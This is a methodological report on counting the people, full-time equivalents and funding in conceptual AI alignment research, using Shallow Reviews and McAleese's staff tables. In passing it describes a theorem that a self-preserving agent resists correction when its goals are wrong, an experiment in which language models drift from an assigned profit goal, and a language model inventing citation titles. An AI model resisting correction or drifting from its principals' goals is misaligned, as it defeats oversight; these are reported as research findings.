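# Estimating how many people and how much money work on conceptual alignment research, and how that has changed

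## What is being counted, and why it is hard to count

AI alignment is the branch of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend. Conceptual alignment research is the part whose main products are definitions, arguments, theorems or formal models, while empirical alignment research is based on experiments on current AI systems. No official body counts the people who do conceptual work or the money that funds it. Existing figures come from volunteers' spreadsheets, reviews of research agendas, surveys and grant databases.

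adamShimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, set out the distinction on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post and discuss such work. On the conceptual side he put "deconfusion", which means working on a muddled idea such as deception, abstraction or power-seeking until people can reason about it clearly, together with the search for solutions to the problems this turns up. Applied research, his word for the empirical side, tests those ideas by experiment and adapts existing fields such as reinforcement learning. He thought the field needed both.

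In replies to commenters, he added two points that affect the count. Mathematics is only a tool here, so an essay without equations can qualify. The division also sorts pieces of research rather than researchers, since the same person may prove a theorem and later run an experiment.

### A theorem and an experiment

Take the question of whether an AI agent keeps its goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, treated it conceptually, for an agent that can rewrite itself. Their agent starts with a utility function $u_1$, a rule that gives every history of events a score between 0 and 1. At each step it picks an action in the world and also the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that will take over at the next step. Success is the expected total of future scores, always by the original function:

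$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-1}u_1(h_k)\right]$$

Here $h_k$ is the history before step $k$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

The running example is a chess program with a bug in its text interface that lets one command reset the program's utility function so that every outcome scores 1. What the program does next depends on how it evaluates its options.

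- If it scores the future by whatever utility function it will have by then, the command is the best move available, and chess no longer matters.
- If it uses its current function but forecasts as though its present policy will stay in charge, then a harmless rewrite and a ruinous one get the same score, and it may damage itself by accident.
- If it uses its current function and also foresees that the rewritten version will do the choosing, it leaves the bug alone, because the rewritten version would lose games.

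The paper's main theorem generalises that last case. If a successor policy would act worse than the original after some possible observation, adopting it has a strictly lower expected score than keeping the original, because the agent gives every possible observation some probability. An agent that chooses optimally will therefore not adopt it. The same argument applies at every step, so only harmless modifications remain. The result requires that the agent know what its modifications will do, and it covers only the situations the agent's own choices lead to. An awkward corollary is that such an agent resists correction if its designers got $u_1$ wrong.

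Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, put a related question to language models. They ran a simulated hedge fund, gave each model the goal of maximising profit, and then fed it news and messages from stakeholders that pushed towards cutting emissions. The score for drift at time $t$ was

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{goal}}-B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

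where the $B$ terms are the sums invested in stocks that serve the assigned goal, in stocks that serve the rival one, and in total. Zero means no drift and 1 means complete drift. Arike and colleagues had introduced the simulation in their *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift, and every agent they evaluated drifted to some extent. In the newer experiment all the models except GPT-4o-mini, the oldest and weakest, stayed close to zero for 30 steps. The team then let the other models take over from a GPT-4o-mini run that had already drifted. Several carried on drifting, and only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 returned reliably to the assigned goal.

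The theorem applies to any agent that meets its assumptions, though no existing system is known to meet them. The experiment covers a few commercial models from 2024 and 2025 in one fictional job and, more tentatively, a second one set in an emergency room. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, cites the 2016 paper as a conditional result about idealised agents and discusses that line of work alongside empirical studies. It does not settle how far either kind of finding applies to language-model systems that revise themselves many times.

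The people behind these two papers are hard to count. The theorem paper has four authors, all at the Australian National University. It grew out of a workshop in the MIRIx series, which is tied to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did much of the early conceptual work. The acknowledgements thank two other workshop participants and three people who read drafts, so the count could be four, six or nine. The experiment paper has six authors: three at different American universities, one independent, and two affiliated with the research training programmes MATS and SPAR. Neither paper records how many hours anyone worked.

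### Heads, full-time equivalents and researcher-years

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international standard for research statistics, defines two measures of research staff, headcount and full-time equivalent (FTE). Headcount is the number of distinct people who do some of the work, whatever their hours. One FTE is one person working full time for the period counted, or several part-timers whose hours add up to that.

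The arithmetic appears in the UNESCO Institute for Statistics' *Researchers (in full-time equivalent) per million inhabitants* (2023), which describes how governments should compute one of the United Nations' development indicators:

$$\text{FTE} = \text{full-time researchers} + \frac{\text{hours that part-time researchers spend on research}}{\text{normal hours of one full-time researcher}}$$

A hypothetical small group is interested in agent foundations, the part of conceptual alignment research that studies agency, goals, decision theory and abstraction. A full working week is 40 hours.

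| Person | Weekly hours on conceptual alignment | Heads | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff researcher at a nonprofit | 40 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Postdoctoral researcher | 20 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Doctoral student | 20 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Engineer at an AI company | 16 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Independent researcher on a grant | 16 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Professor | 8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Total | 120 | 6 | 3.0 |

One of the six people works full time, and the other five contribute a total of 80 hours a week, equivalent to two more full-time workers at 40 hours each. The group therefore has a headcount of six but only three full-time equivalents (FTEs). Counting only people for whom this is the whole job gives one, which is also a correct count.

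Headcount can also change while the FTE total stays the same. If the staff researcher leaves and five students join for one day a week each, headcount rises from six to ten and the FTE total remains 3.0. Headcount may be the better measure for judging whether a tradition of thought will die out because too few people know it. FTEs are closer to measuring how much work gets done, although they treat five students' separate days as equal to one person's unbroken week, which seems doubtful for this kind of work.

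A researcher-year is one FTE sustained for one year. If the independent researcher's grant runs out after six months and everyone else carries on, the group delivers 2.8 researcher-years that year. This is the natural unit for comparing work with money, since a grant pays for somebody's time over a certain period.

Converting a headcount into FTEs requires knowing how many hours each person spends on the work, which outsiders rarely know. Even the UNESCO Institute for Statistics sometimes estimates FTEs from headcounts when it fills gaps in its regional totals. The conversion rate is one half for the invented group of six above, but someone has to find out the rate for real conceptual researchers. An estimate that gives a number of "researchers" without saying whether it counts heads or FTEs could easily be off by a factor of two.

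### Who wants the number

People want such counts in alignment for much the same reason as in science policy generally. Gavin opens the 2023 Shallow Review, a volunteer-made index of alignment research agendas, by observing that nobody can optimise an allocation of resources without knowing what the current one is. The foreword to the OECD manual similarly describes documenting people and money as a first step towards learning how to direct them.

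Funders have the most direct use for an estimate. A grant that pays for two researchers adds 10% to a field of 20 FTEs, but only about 0.3% to technical AI safety as a whole, which *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts at roughly 600 FTEs. If researchers take the best problems first, the same money does more good in the smaller field.

The argument depends mostly on that "if", though. The count shows how much a grant would enlarge the field, but not whether the field should be enlarged. A field may be small because funders overlooked it, or because capable people tried it and moved on. In a comment on adamShimi's post, Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, explained that MIRI had begun to diversify away from its traditional research mainly because powerful AI seemed likely to arrive sooner. MIRI still thought more of that research would be useful, but doubted there was time to finish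 the core of it. A funder who shares that doubt can accept that very few people work in the field and still decline to fund more.

Researchers choosing a field face the same decision about their own working years. They want to know how crowded a topic is and whether it has enough people to learn from and enough paid positions. The Shallow Review aims to answer, among other things, roughly how many people are working on something. Career advice also draws on such figures. For example, an October 2025 post arguing that advice to pivot into AI safety is miscalibrated links to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*.

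Some critics say that conceptual work is disappearing. adamShimi wrote in 2021 that applied research had "completely dwarfed" it in researchers, publications and prestige. He blamed incentives, since universities teach programming and machine learning, employers and journals recognise those skills, and hardly anyone teaches deconfusion. He gave no figures, but he did say that seven years earlier MIRI had been pretty much the whole field. If so, the conceptual share began near 100 per cent and had to fall once people doing other kinds of work joined. We would therefore expect a falling share even if the number of conceptual researchers had doubled, so we need head counts to tell whether that number grew or shrank.

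### Why nobody can look it up

The UNESCO Institute for Statistics holds data on researchers in over 140 countries, gathered through a yearly questionnaire and from partner organisations. The figures come from national surveys and are broken down by sector of employment, field of science, sex and age, so they don't separate out alignment research. A mathematician who proves theorems about self-modifying agents is counted under mathematics or computer science. Some countries do not fully cover private business, and a person living on a personal grant may have no employer to report them. Unlike medicine and law, alignment has no professional register, and people can start working on it without a licence and stop without telling anyone.

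Counting published authors is a poor way to measure how many people do conceptual work. adamShimi reported that, as far as he knew, machine-learning conferences and journals almost never accepted such work, apart from some workshop papers. It may instead appear in a forum post, a long comment or a private document. The Shallow Review lists the 2023 output of the theory team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, as "Nothing public", although the team was working on a framework for reasoning about neural networks. A count based on papers would have included nobody from the team that year. The Review is also incomplete. Gavin says he did not seek out secret work, or the notable amount of work by academics and ordinary laboratories who do not describe it as alignment.

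Counting errors matter more when the numbers are small. If a topic has two researchers and a counter misses one, the estimate is off by half, whereas missing one person among 600 hardly matters. People also move from a training programme to a university to a grant of their own, and some hold two of these positions at once, so one person can appear on two lists or on neither. The topics change too. Gavin noted that the active agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field, and complained that nobody kept track of which ones researchers had abandoned and which they had only renamed. In the records, a renamed agenda looks like one agenda ending and another starting.

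The estimates also rely on a good deal of judgement. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives staff numbers that its author, when asked, called an "intuitive guess" based on each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and output. He added that this method can miss people at large organisations who work on safety only some of the time, and that there may be many of them. Several of the comments beneath the analysis are in effect questions about who is counted.

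That question is harder for conceptual research because even people in the field disagree about where it ends. Bensinger asked adamShimi how to classify software experiments that test ideas about wholly new foundations for AI, outside present-day machine learning. adamShimi answered that the experiments are applied and the rest is conceptual. This is consistent, but it means that anyone counting has to split a single project, and perhaps a single person's week, between the two categories.

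### The order of the work

The estimator therefore has to start with a definition, including written decisions about borderline work, because every later number depends on it. The estimator then counts the people who are easiest to find, by listing either organisations or research agendas and assigning FTEs to each, and adds the people such lists tend to miss: independents, part-timers, and academics who call their subject something else. Counting money comes after this, because grant records often include people or projects that no team page shows, and because sorting grants into conceptual and empirical requires the same definition as sorting people.

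The last step is comparing years, which requires using the same definition and unit for both. An estimator who counted heads in the invented group one year and FTEs the next would report that it had shrunk by half, even though all six people still worked there.

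## Deciding which research counts as conceptual

An estimator can define conceptual work by its topic, its method, or how far it is from a publishable result. Applied to one 2025 table of organisations, a narrow definition gives 8 FTEs and a wide one gives 48.

### Sorting by topic

The quickest way to decide which research counts as conceptual is to list subjects and count everyone who works on them. Gavin did roughly this in 2023, with a "Theory" heading that included agency, corrigibility, ontology and cooperation. Corrigibility is an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. Ontology here means the concepts an AI uses to divide up the world, and researchers working on natural abstractions study whether different minds end up with similar concepts. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in the same series, also has a Theory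 section, which includes agent foundations, corrigibility and natural abstractions.

A topic list is easy to apply because an agenda's name usually shows whether it belongs, but a topic doesn't determine how people work on it. Shard theory began as a way of thinking about agents as bundles of competing influences. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) lists its descendants under Theory, but the same entry describes the work as now "more of an empirical ML agenda". Decision theory is central to agent foundations, yet one of the outputs in that review is a dataset of decision-theory questions.

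Topic lists also miss conceptual work on subjects that sound empirical. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, is mostly experimental. But Arb Research's list of interpretability work includes a paper on how causal abstraction supports computational explanation and one by the philosopher David Chalmers on "propositional interpretability", and a count that excluded the whole topic would leave out both.

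### Sorting by method

The recent reviews also give many agendas a "broad approach", and one of the options is "maths/philosophy", which Arb Research explains as "providing concepts for the other approaches". This looks like exactly the label a counter needs. Arb Research credits the scheme to Richard Ngo's *Defining alignment research* (2024), but Ngo's grid has no such category:

| | Average-case | Pessimistic-case | Worst-case |
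|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Adversarial robustness |
| Behaviourist science | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Cognitivist science | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

The columns run from improving a model's usual behaviour to preventing its rarest and worst behaviour. The rows separate making things work, describing what models do, and understanding the internal processes that make them do it. Ngo took the names of the last two rows from psychology, where behaviourists once held that internal mental states could not be studied scientifically. He wanted the grid to separate alignment research from capabilities research, which makes AI systems more capable, not to separate theory from experiment. The closer work lies to the bottom right, the more he counts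 it as alignment research. He calls the exact placement of each subfield "inherently subjective".

Nothing in the original grid can therefore serve as the boundary. Agent foundations shares its row with two kinds of interpretability. Counting the whole row would include the reverse engineering of neural networks, which Arb Research labels cognitivist science and puts at 100 to 200 FTEs, so experimenters would far outnumber conceptual researchers in the total. The worst-case column has the same problem because it includes AI control, which tests ways of getting useful work out of a model that may be trying to sabotage that work.

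The remaining category is maths/philosophy, which the reviewers added, and it omits some work that a reader looking for theorists would expect to find there. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* applies the label to Dovetail Research, a small group formalising ideas such as agency, and to formal work on corrigibility. It labels Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda "cognitive", although the agenda is an attempt at a mathematical theory of agents and its outputs that year include one called "Time complexity for deterministic string machines". In 2025 Arb Research labelled "tiling agents" cognitivist science. Tiling is the problem of whether an agent that modifies itself keeps its goals, which is also the subject of the theorem by Everitt and colleagues. Taking the label literally would therefore exclude their paper, even though it consists of definitions and proofs.

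The reviewers are right to label Kosoy's work "cognitive", since they use the term for research that aims to understand the algorithms. Whether the research is conceptual is a separate question.

A better rule about method is the definition used so far, which classifies research by its main product. It includes Kosoy's and Chalmers's work and the tiling results, but excludes the decision-theory dataset. It is slower to apply because someone has to look at the papers themselves. It does not require mathematics, so it includes work such as some of Paul Christiano's, which a commenter on Ngo's post described as aiming at robust methods without yet being very precise.

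### Sorting by distance from a publishable result

Some people, with some justification, think of conceptual work as work that won't yield a paper soon. Arb Research tries to include early-stage work but admits that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems one can already write a paper about.

As a rule for counting, though, this would leave out published theory and include some engineering. Plenty of theory is published. Arb Research's Theory section for 2025 includes a paper on regret bounds by Alexander Appel and Kosoy, and Elliott Thornley's proposal for agents that do not resist shutdown. The rule would exclude both because they were published. Arb Research also names three groups that were active that year but had no public technical safety output. One is the "Cognitive Software" project at the company Conjecture, which builds tools for writing and running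 AI programs that people can follow step by step. The rule would count this project because it had no such output, even though the work is largely engineering.

Some researchers also withhold results, so outsiders can't distinguish them from researchers who have nothing to publish. Ngo notes that MIRI was secretive about its agent foundations research because it thought the work might advance AI capabilities.

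Classifying research as conceptual because it is far from publication also makes the count depend on editors' decisions. If a conference began to accept more conceptual papers, the measured size of the field would shrink even if researchers kept doing the same work. Distance from publication is better treated as a reason to expect an undercount and to write to groups to ask about unpublished work.

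### Whether it is alignment work at all

All this assumes that the research is about alignment, which is not obvious when the researcher is a game theorist or a philosopher at a university. One commenter on Ngo's post proposed defining alignment research by the researcher's goals, as whatever people do primarily to make AIs aligned. Ngo replied that science works better when people judge the research rather than the motives behind it. He said that under the commenter's definition, someone could read all of Chris Olah's interpretability work and still not know whether Olah was an alignment researcher.

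Ngo says that wanting to understand how agency works is a big motivation for many agent foundations researchers. The commenter would call research done purely out of that interest basic science, so a motive test could leave people in the most central part of the field out of the count. The commenter defended the test by saying that people usually state their motives, which makes motives easier to judge than the long-run effects of research. That is reasonable for a survey, which can ask people about their motives. Someone counting from public records has mostly the research to go on, and should classify it by its content.

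Sorting research by usefulness would be even worse, because whoever did the counting would end up counting the work they like. Ngo thinks that it is hard to predict what a piece of research will affect, and that alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good.

A fair test is whether the work addresses a problem about AI systems' goals or behaviour that the alignment literature recognises, though some cases remain doubtful. For example, Vincent Conitzer's laboratory, FOCAL, studies game theory for AI agents, but in a self-criticism submitted to the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, it called its theory of change "not clearly relevant to superintelligent AI".

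### Hard cases

The table shows how the three boundaries apply to work that people in the field could reasonably classify as conceptual or not. Timaeus and Simplex are small groups that use mathematics to study neural networks, and UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.

| Case | Topic is agency, corrigibility or abstraction | Main product is conceptual | No near-term publishable result |
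|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic explanations at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Out | In | In for 2023, out for 2025 |
| Guarantees for debate at UK AISI | Out | In | Out |
| Singular learning theory at Timaeus | Out | Partly | Out |
| Simplex | Borderline | Partly | Out |
| Game theory for several AIs | In only if the list adds cooperation | Theorems in, experiments out | Out |
| Philosophers at AI companies | Mostly out | Essays in, training documents out | In for internal work |
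| People who switch during the year | Varies by project | Partly | Varies by project |

ARC's theory team wants to predict when a new input will make a neural network do something extreme. Running the network on random inputs will rarely reveal behaviour that occurs once in a billion runs, so the team looks for formal explanations of how the network works that could be used to calculate the probability of such behaviour. Its current goal, as Arb Research describes it, is a method that is certifiably at least as accurate as sampling. The team studies ordinary neural networks, which is why the reviews label its work both cognitive and maths/philosophy. But it mostly produces conjectures and formal arguments, so its work counts as conceptual. The publication rule is unstable, as the last column shows, because the team had nothing public in 2023 and several listed outputs two years later.

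Debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposing answers and a human judges, on the theory that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. UK AISI's theorists use complexity theory, game theory and learning theory to try to prove what this process would achieve given enough good human data, training time and network capacity. Such a proof clearly counts as conceptual research. Arb Research estimates that 5 to 10 FTEs work on this agenda, but they are hard to identify in a table of organisations, which may show only the institute as a whole. Adding up papers by agenda can also overcount, because Arb Research lists one safety-case sketch based on debate under three agendas.

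Theory and experiment are harder to separate at Timaeus. The group uses singular learning theory to detect when new structure forms in a neural network during training. This theory is a branch of mathematical statistics about models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. The outputs that Arb Research lists for people connected with the group include *Programs as Singularities*, which is mathematics, and *Embryology of a Language Model*, which studies a network as it trains. Simplex also mixes theory and experiment. It asks whether some simple structure underlies the internal "beliefs" of all well-trained models, which is nearly the natural-abstractions question, and then looks for that structure in real networks. Counting either group as wholly conceptual or wholly empirical would put the estimate off by at least one person, which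 is a large error for groups this small.

Individual papers on several interacting AIs are easier to classify as conceptual or empirical. Arb Research estimates that 10 FTEs work on the theory of aligning multiple AIs. This work includes a mathematical paper by Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Conitzer on games between programs that can simulate one another, and experiments on whether communication helps language models cooperate. The people overlap even more than the papers do. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists Oesterheld under both Conitzer's laboratory and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit concerned with conflict between future AIs, so adding the two entries could count him twice.

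The work of philosophers at AI companies is hard to classify. Arb Research lists Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, both at Anthropic, under "model specs and constitutions", the written descriptions of values and rules that companies train their models to follow. Carlsmith's essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* counts as conceptual research because it makes an argument. Whether a constitution counts is less clear. It contains definitions and reasons, but it is written for use in training, which makes it closer to a training input than to a research finding. The cleanest solution is probably to count the hours spent on essays and leave out those spent drafting text for training, though outsiders can only guess how the time is divided.

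People who switch between theory and experiments need the same treatment. Arb Research names Jacob Pfau, for instance, under both asymptotic guarantees and interpretability. If person $i$ works $f_i$ FTEs on alignment and spends a share $s_i$ of that time on conceptual work, the conceptual total is

$$C=\sum_i f_i s_i$$

Counted by time, a full-time researcher who proves theorems for four months of the year and runs experiments for eight adds a third of an FTE. Labeling each person by what they mostly do would count this researcher as zero. If they spent seven months on theory the next year, the count would rise by one full researcher, even though they had done only three more months of theory.

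### Four totals from one table

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, by Stephen McAleese, lists technical safety organisations with an estimated number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) for each. The estimates for organisations still active in 2025 add up to 604 FTEs. McAleese gives each organisation a subject category, such as agent foundations or interpretability, but does not classify any as conceptual. This report defines the four nested groupings below.

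| Definition | Organisations added at this step | Total FTEs | Share of 604 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations alone | CORAL 2, Dovetail 5, Orthogonal 1 | 8 | 1.3% |
| Adding other mainly theoretical work | ARC 4, Steven Byrnes 1 | 13 | 2.2% |
| Adding interdisciplinary, values, provable-safety and multi-agent groups | PIBBSS 5, ACS 5, Meaning Alignment Institute 3, ARIA 1, Softmax 3, Conitzer's group 8 | 38 | 6.3% |
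| Adding mathematical interpretability | Timaeus 8, Simplex 2 | 48 | 7.9% |

CORAL is Kosoy's group, and Orthogonal, listed at one FTE, works on formally specified goals. Byrnes studies how the brain produces social and moral instincts and whether AI could have something similar. Of the groups in the third row, PIBBSS brings in researchers from other disciplines, ACS studies systems made of many agents, and the Meaning Alignment Institute works on what human values are. ARIA is a British government research agency that funds work on provable safety, and Softmax is a company working on how AI agents align with one another.

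The widest total is six times the narrowest, and most of the difference comes from the third row, where Conitzer's group alone has as many FTEs as the whole of agent foundations. The table is also least informative about this row, since it doesn't show how much of these groups' time goes into theory. Counting half of every organisation in the last two rows gives 30.5 FTEs, or 5.0%. The half is arbitrary, but for most of them it is probably closer to the truth than counting none or all.

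All four totals omit two of the hard cases. McAleese counts all 50 FTEs at UK AISI under evaluations, including its debate theorists. He lists the Center on Long-Term Risk, with 5 FTEs, in a separate table of non-technical organisations, although the 2024 Shallow Review labels its work maths/philosophy. Adding those 5 FTEs and Arb Research's estimate of 5 to 10 for the debate theorists would bring the widest total to between 58 and 63, about a tenth of the field. This is only a rough check because it combines guesses from two sources. Philosophers at AI companies would add a little more.

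Restricting the count to active rows also matters, because the table still lists MIRI under agent foundations, with 10 FTEs and 2024 as its year of closure. Including it would raise the agent foundations total from 8 to 18, a larger error than misclassifying ARC. The small totals also depend heavily on single guesses. Dovetail accounts for 5 of the 8 FTEs, while the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* gave it 2 for the previous year. The group may have grown, or the two estimators may have counted its part-timers differently.

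### Writing the rule and checking it

The estimator should write the rule down before looking at any totals. Otherwise, even an honest estimator will find equally good reasons to stop at 8 or go on to 48, depending on whether they want to show that conceptual work is dying out or that the field is healthy. A usable rule covers the following points.

- What makes a project alignment work, judged from its content.
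- Which products count as conceptual, with a test for mixed papers. One workable test is to ask whether the paper would still have a main result if its authors deleted the experiments.
- How to divide people and groups that do both, and what share to assume when nobody knows.
- Decisions on named borderline cases, such as constitutions and game-theory experiments.
- The period covered, and whether organisations that closed during it count.

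Two people should then classify the same list without seeing each other's answers. The percentage on which they agree is a misleading measure here, because most organisations in AI safety are plainly empirical and anyone will agree about those. Cohen's kappa, a statistic introduced by the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of items on which the classifiers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept its totals of yeses and noes but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

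Suppose one classifier applies the 13-FTE definition and another the 38-FTE definition to the 66 active rows printed in McAleese's table. The first says yes to 5 rows and the second to 11, including the same 5. They agree on 60 rows out of 66, so $p_o$ is 0.91. Chance agreement is

$$p_e=\frac{5}{66}\times\frac{11}{66}+\frac{61}{66}\times\frac{55}{66}\approx 0.78$$

and kappa comes to about 0.58, which people usually read as moderate. So two classifiers can agree on 91% of the organisations and still report totals that differ almost threefold. Kappa gives a better warning than the raw percentage, but it weighs every row equally, and a dispute about Conitzer's 8 FTEs matters more than one about ARIA's single FTE. The estimator should therefore also report the number of FTEs in dispute, which here is 25. Kappa in this form needs yes-or-no answers, so each classifier should first record whether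 a group is mainly conceptual and only then estimate the fraction.

After recording their disagreements, the two classifiers can discuss them and amend the rule. If they disagree about several groups of the same kind, such as groups that prove a theorem and then test it on a network, the rule is vague about how to classify them. After amending the rule, they need to reclassify the whole list, including the rows they had agreed on.

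Arb Research's review shows how far current practice is from measuring agreement between labellers. Arb divided about 70 agendas among its team, asked 50 researchers for a quick review in their own areas, and describes its labels for approach as its "best guess". Its account of its methods gives no figure for agreement, so readers can't tell how often a second person would have chosen a different label. The omission is understandable, since Arb spent only about two hours on each entry.

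Arb Research used a language model to filter links for its review and provisionally assign them to agendas, but found that it systematically left things out and ended up reclassifying the links by hand. It also tried having AI revise the list of agendas to fit the papers, and called the results not very good. After the review was published, a commenter from AE Studio, a company with an entry in it, pointed out that three of the outputs listed for the company had invented titles attached to correct links. A language model may still be useful as a second classifier for finding rows that deserve another look, if a person checks every answer that changes the total.

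The published estimate should give a narrow and a broad total, each with a list of the organisations included and the fraction assigned to each, so that readers who disagree about one group can move it and recalculate the totals. The natural choices from McAleese's table are 13 and 48. The figure of 8 is also worth publishing, but labelled as agent foundations, because as a total for conceptual research it leaves out even ARC.

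## Counting staff organisation by organisation

Most published figures for the size of the AI safety field come from listing organisations, assigning each a number of FTEs and adding them up. McAleese has done this twice, in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Both posts try to cover all of technical AI safety. An estimate for conceptual alignment made by selecting the relevant groups from his tables will include any errors in those groups' entries.

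### From a list to a growth rate

McAleese's 2025 spreadsheet lists each organisation's category, when it started, when it closed if it has, and his guess at its FTEs. For the 2022 count, he ranked his sources from most to least reliable: web pages listing an organisation's researchers, people who worked there, a count of the distinct authors of its papers and posts, and LinkedIn's staff figures.

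The estimates for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley, show how much this method depends on judgement. In 2022 McAleese found 40 people on its website: eight researchers, 21 graduate students and 11 interns. He lowered his estimate from 30 to 25, with a range of 5 to 50, because he doubted that all of them worked there full time and thought he had already counted some of them elsewhere. In 2025 he estimated 10. A member of the group replied that its technical staff was about 18 FTEs. Outsiders could see the names but not how much of each person's time went into safety.

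The 2022 rows add up to 277 technical FTEs, which McAleese rounded to 300. This includes 80 in a row called "Other", for people outside the listed organisations. The 2025 table has no such row. It lists 604 FTEs at active organisations, of which McAleese counts 67, plus 25 at three that had closed. The five largest rows are the UK's AI Security Institute with 50, Anthropic with 40, the model-testing organisation METR with 31, and Google DeepMind and Apart Research with 30 each. Together they make up 30% of the active total.

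To get a growth rate, McAleese worked out a total for each year from 2010 to 2025 and fitted an exponential curve:

$$N(t)=N_0(1+g)^{t-2010}$$

Here $N_0$ is the fitted number of FTEs in 2010 and $g$ is the yearly growth rate. He found $g=0.21$, so the number of FTEs grew 21% a year, doubling about every 3.6 years. The number of organisations grew slightly faster, at 24% a year. The 2022 post had estimated that the number of researchers grew 28% a year since 2000.

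A simpler calculation uses only the two headline totals. Going from 300 to 604 in three years requires growth of

$$\left(\frac{604}{300}\right)^{1/3}-1\approx 0.26$$

or 26% a year. But that answer depends heavily on which figure one takes for 2022, and the two posts support several.

| Figure used for 2022 | FTEs | Yearly growth to 604 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 table without the "Other" row | 197 | 45% |
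| Whole 2022 table | 277 | 30% |
| Rounded headline | 300 | 26% |
| 2025 table, organisations dated 2022 or earlier, at their 2025 sizes | 386 | 16% |

The first rate is too high because the 2025 list is wider than the 2022 list. Matching the two lists row by row shows by how much.

| Active organisations in the 2025 table | Rows | FTEs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Also in the 2022 technical table | 17 | 223 |
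| Dated 2022 or earlier, but missing from that table | 20 | 143 |
| Newer | 29 | 238 |

The 17 organisations in the first row had 167 FTEs in 2022, so they grew by about 10% a year. Nearly all of that growth came from Anthropic, which went from 15 to 40, and Apart Research, which went from 4 to 30. The other 15 together went from 148 to 153. As far as these tables can show, most of the growth in technical AI safety over these three years came from new organisations.

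The 143 FTEs in the middle row are harder to interpret. These organisations existed in 2022, according to the table's dates, so they should have been counted in the earlier total too. Some of their people may have been in the "Other" row, which included participants in the training programme MATS, and McAleese had counted one of the organisations, Epoch AI, as non-technical. He apparently hadn't found the rest or hadn't thought to include them.

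McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 FTEs for 2025, about 20% below his "true value" of 604. The 604 is itself an estimate, and it includes 20 organisations that the earlier table lacked. Without them, it would be 461, and the forecast would have been slightly too high.

### Filling in the past

Neither post contains yearly staff records. McAleese had one staff count for each organisation and used a rule to estimate the counts for earlier years, a procedure called backcasting. The two posts use different rules, and the choice of rule affects the estimates for the early years more than any other part of the method.

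Take an organisation that started in 2015 and has 10 people in 2025. The 2022 post assumes that staff grow in a straight line, starting from zero. When McAleese described the rule again in 2025 he had it starting from one person, which makes more sense for an organisation that exists. If $f$ is the founding year, $T$ the year of the count and $N$ the staff in that year, the rule starting from one gives

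$$n(t)=1+(N-1)\frac{t-f}{T-f}$$

The 2025 post simply uses $n(t)=N$ for every year since the organisation started.

| Year | Growth from zero | Growth from one | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 2018 | 3 | 3.7 | 10 |
| 2020 | 5 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 2022 | 7 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 2025 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Researcher-years, 2015 to 2025 | 55 | 60.5 | 110 |

All three rules give the same headcount for 2025. For 2015, the constant rule gives ten times as many people as the rule that assumes growth from one person, and over the whole period it gives nearly twice as many researcher-years.

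The clearest case is Google DeepMind, which the table lists as founded in 2010 with 30 safety FTEs. The constant rule therefore counts 30 safety researchers there from its first year, and they make up more than half of the total of 56 for 2015. A commenter who was around at the time guessed that at most 30 people were then doing what he would have called research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed that his own figure was too high and gave DeepMind as the example.

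The total nearly doubles the following year, from 56 to 108, because the table dates five groups to 2016 and counts each at its full 2025 size from the start. Two of the five are OpenAI and David Krueger's research group, with 15 FTEs each, although McAleese had estimated only 7 in Krueger's group in 2022 and had called its founding year a rough guess. A wrong founding year can move 15 people by several years under the constant rule, but it has little effect under the old rule because a new group adds only one person.

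Assuming that each organisation in the same 2025 table grew from one FTE gives totals of about 25 FTEs for 2015 and 34 for 2016. These estimates also assume that organisations that later closed reached full size in their last year. The 2015 figure fits the commenter's recollection. McAleese suggested the older rule might be more realistic, though he noted it would be wrong for organisations that grow quickly and then level off.

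McAleese's own earlier estimates provide another test of the constant rule. Nineteen organisations are on both of his lists and existed in 2022, according to the dates in the 2025 table. The rule gives them a total of 243 FTEs for that year, while McAleese estimated 193 at the time. The errors for individual organisations are proportionally larger and go both ways. The rule gives Anthropic 40 people in 2022 instead of 15, and CHAI 10 instead of 25.

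Overstating staff numbers in the early years also makes growth look slower. Between 2015 and 2025, the total grows by 27% a year under the constant rule and by 37% a year if each organisation is assumed to have grown from one staff member, with the same total in 2025. The published rate of 21% is therefore probably too low for the listed organisations, even though the 2025 total may be accurate.

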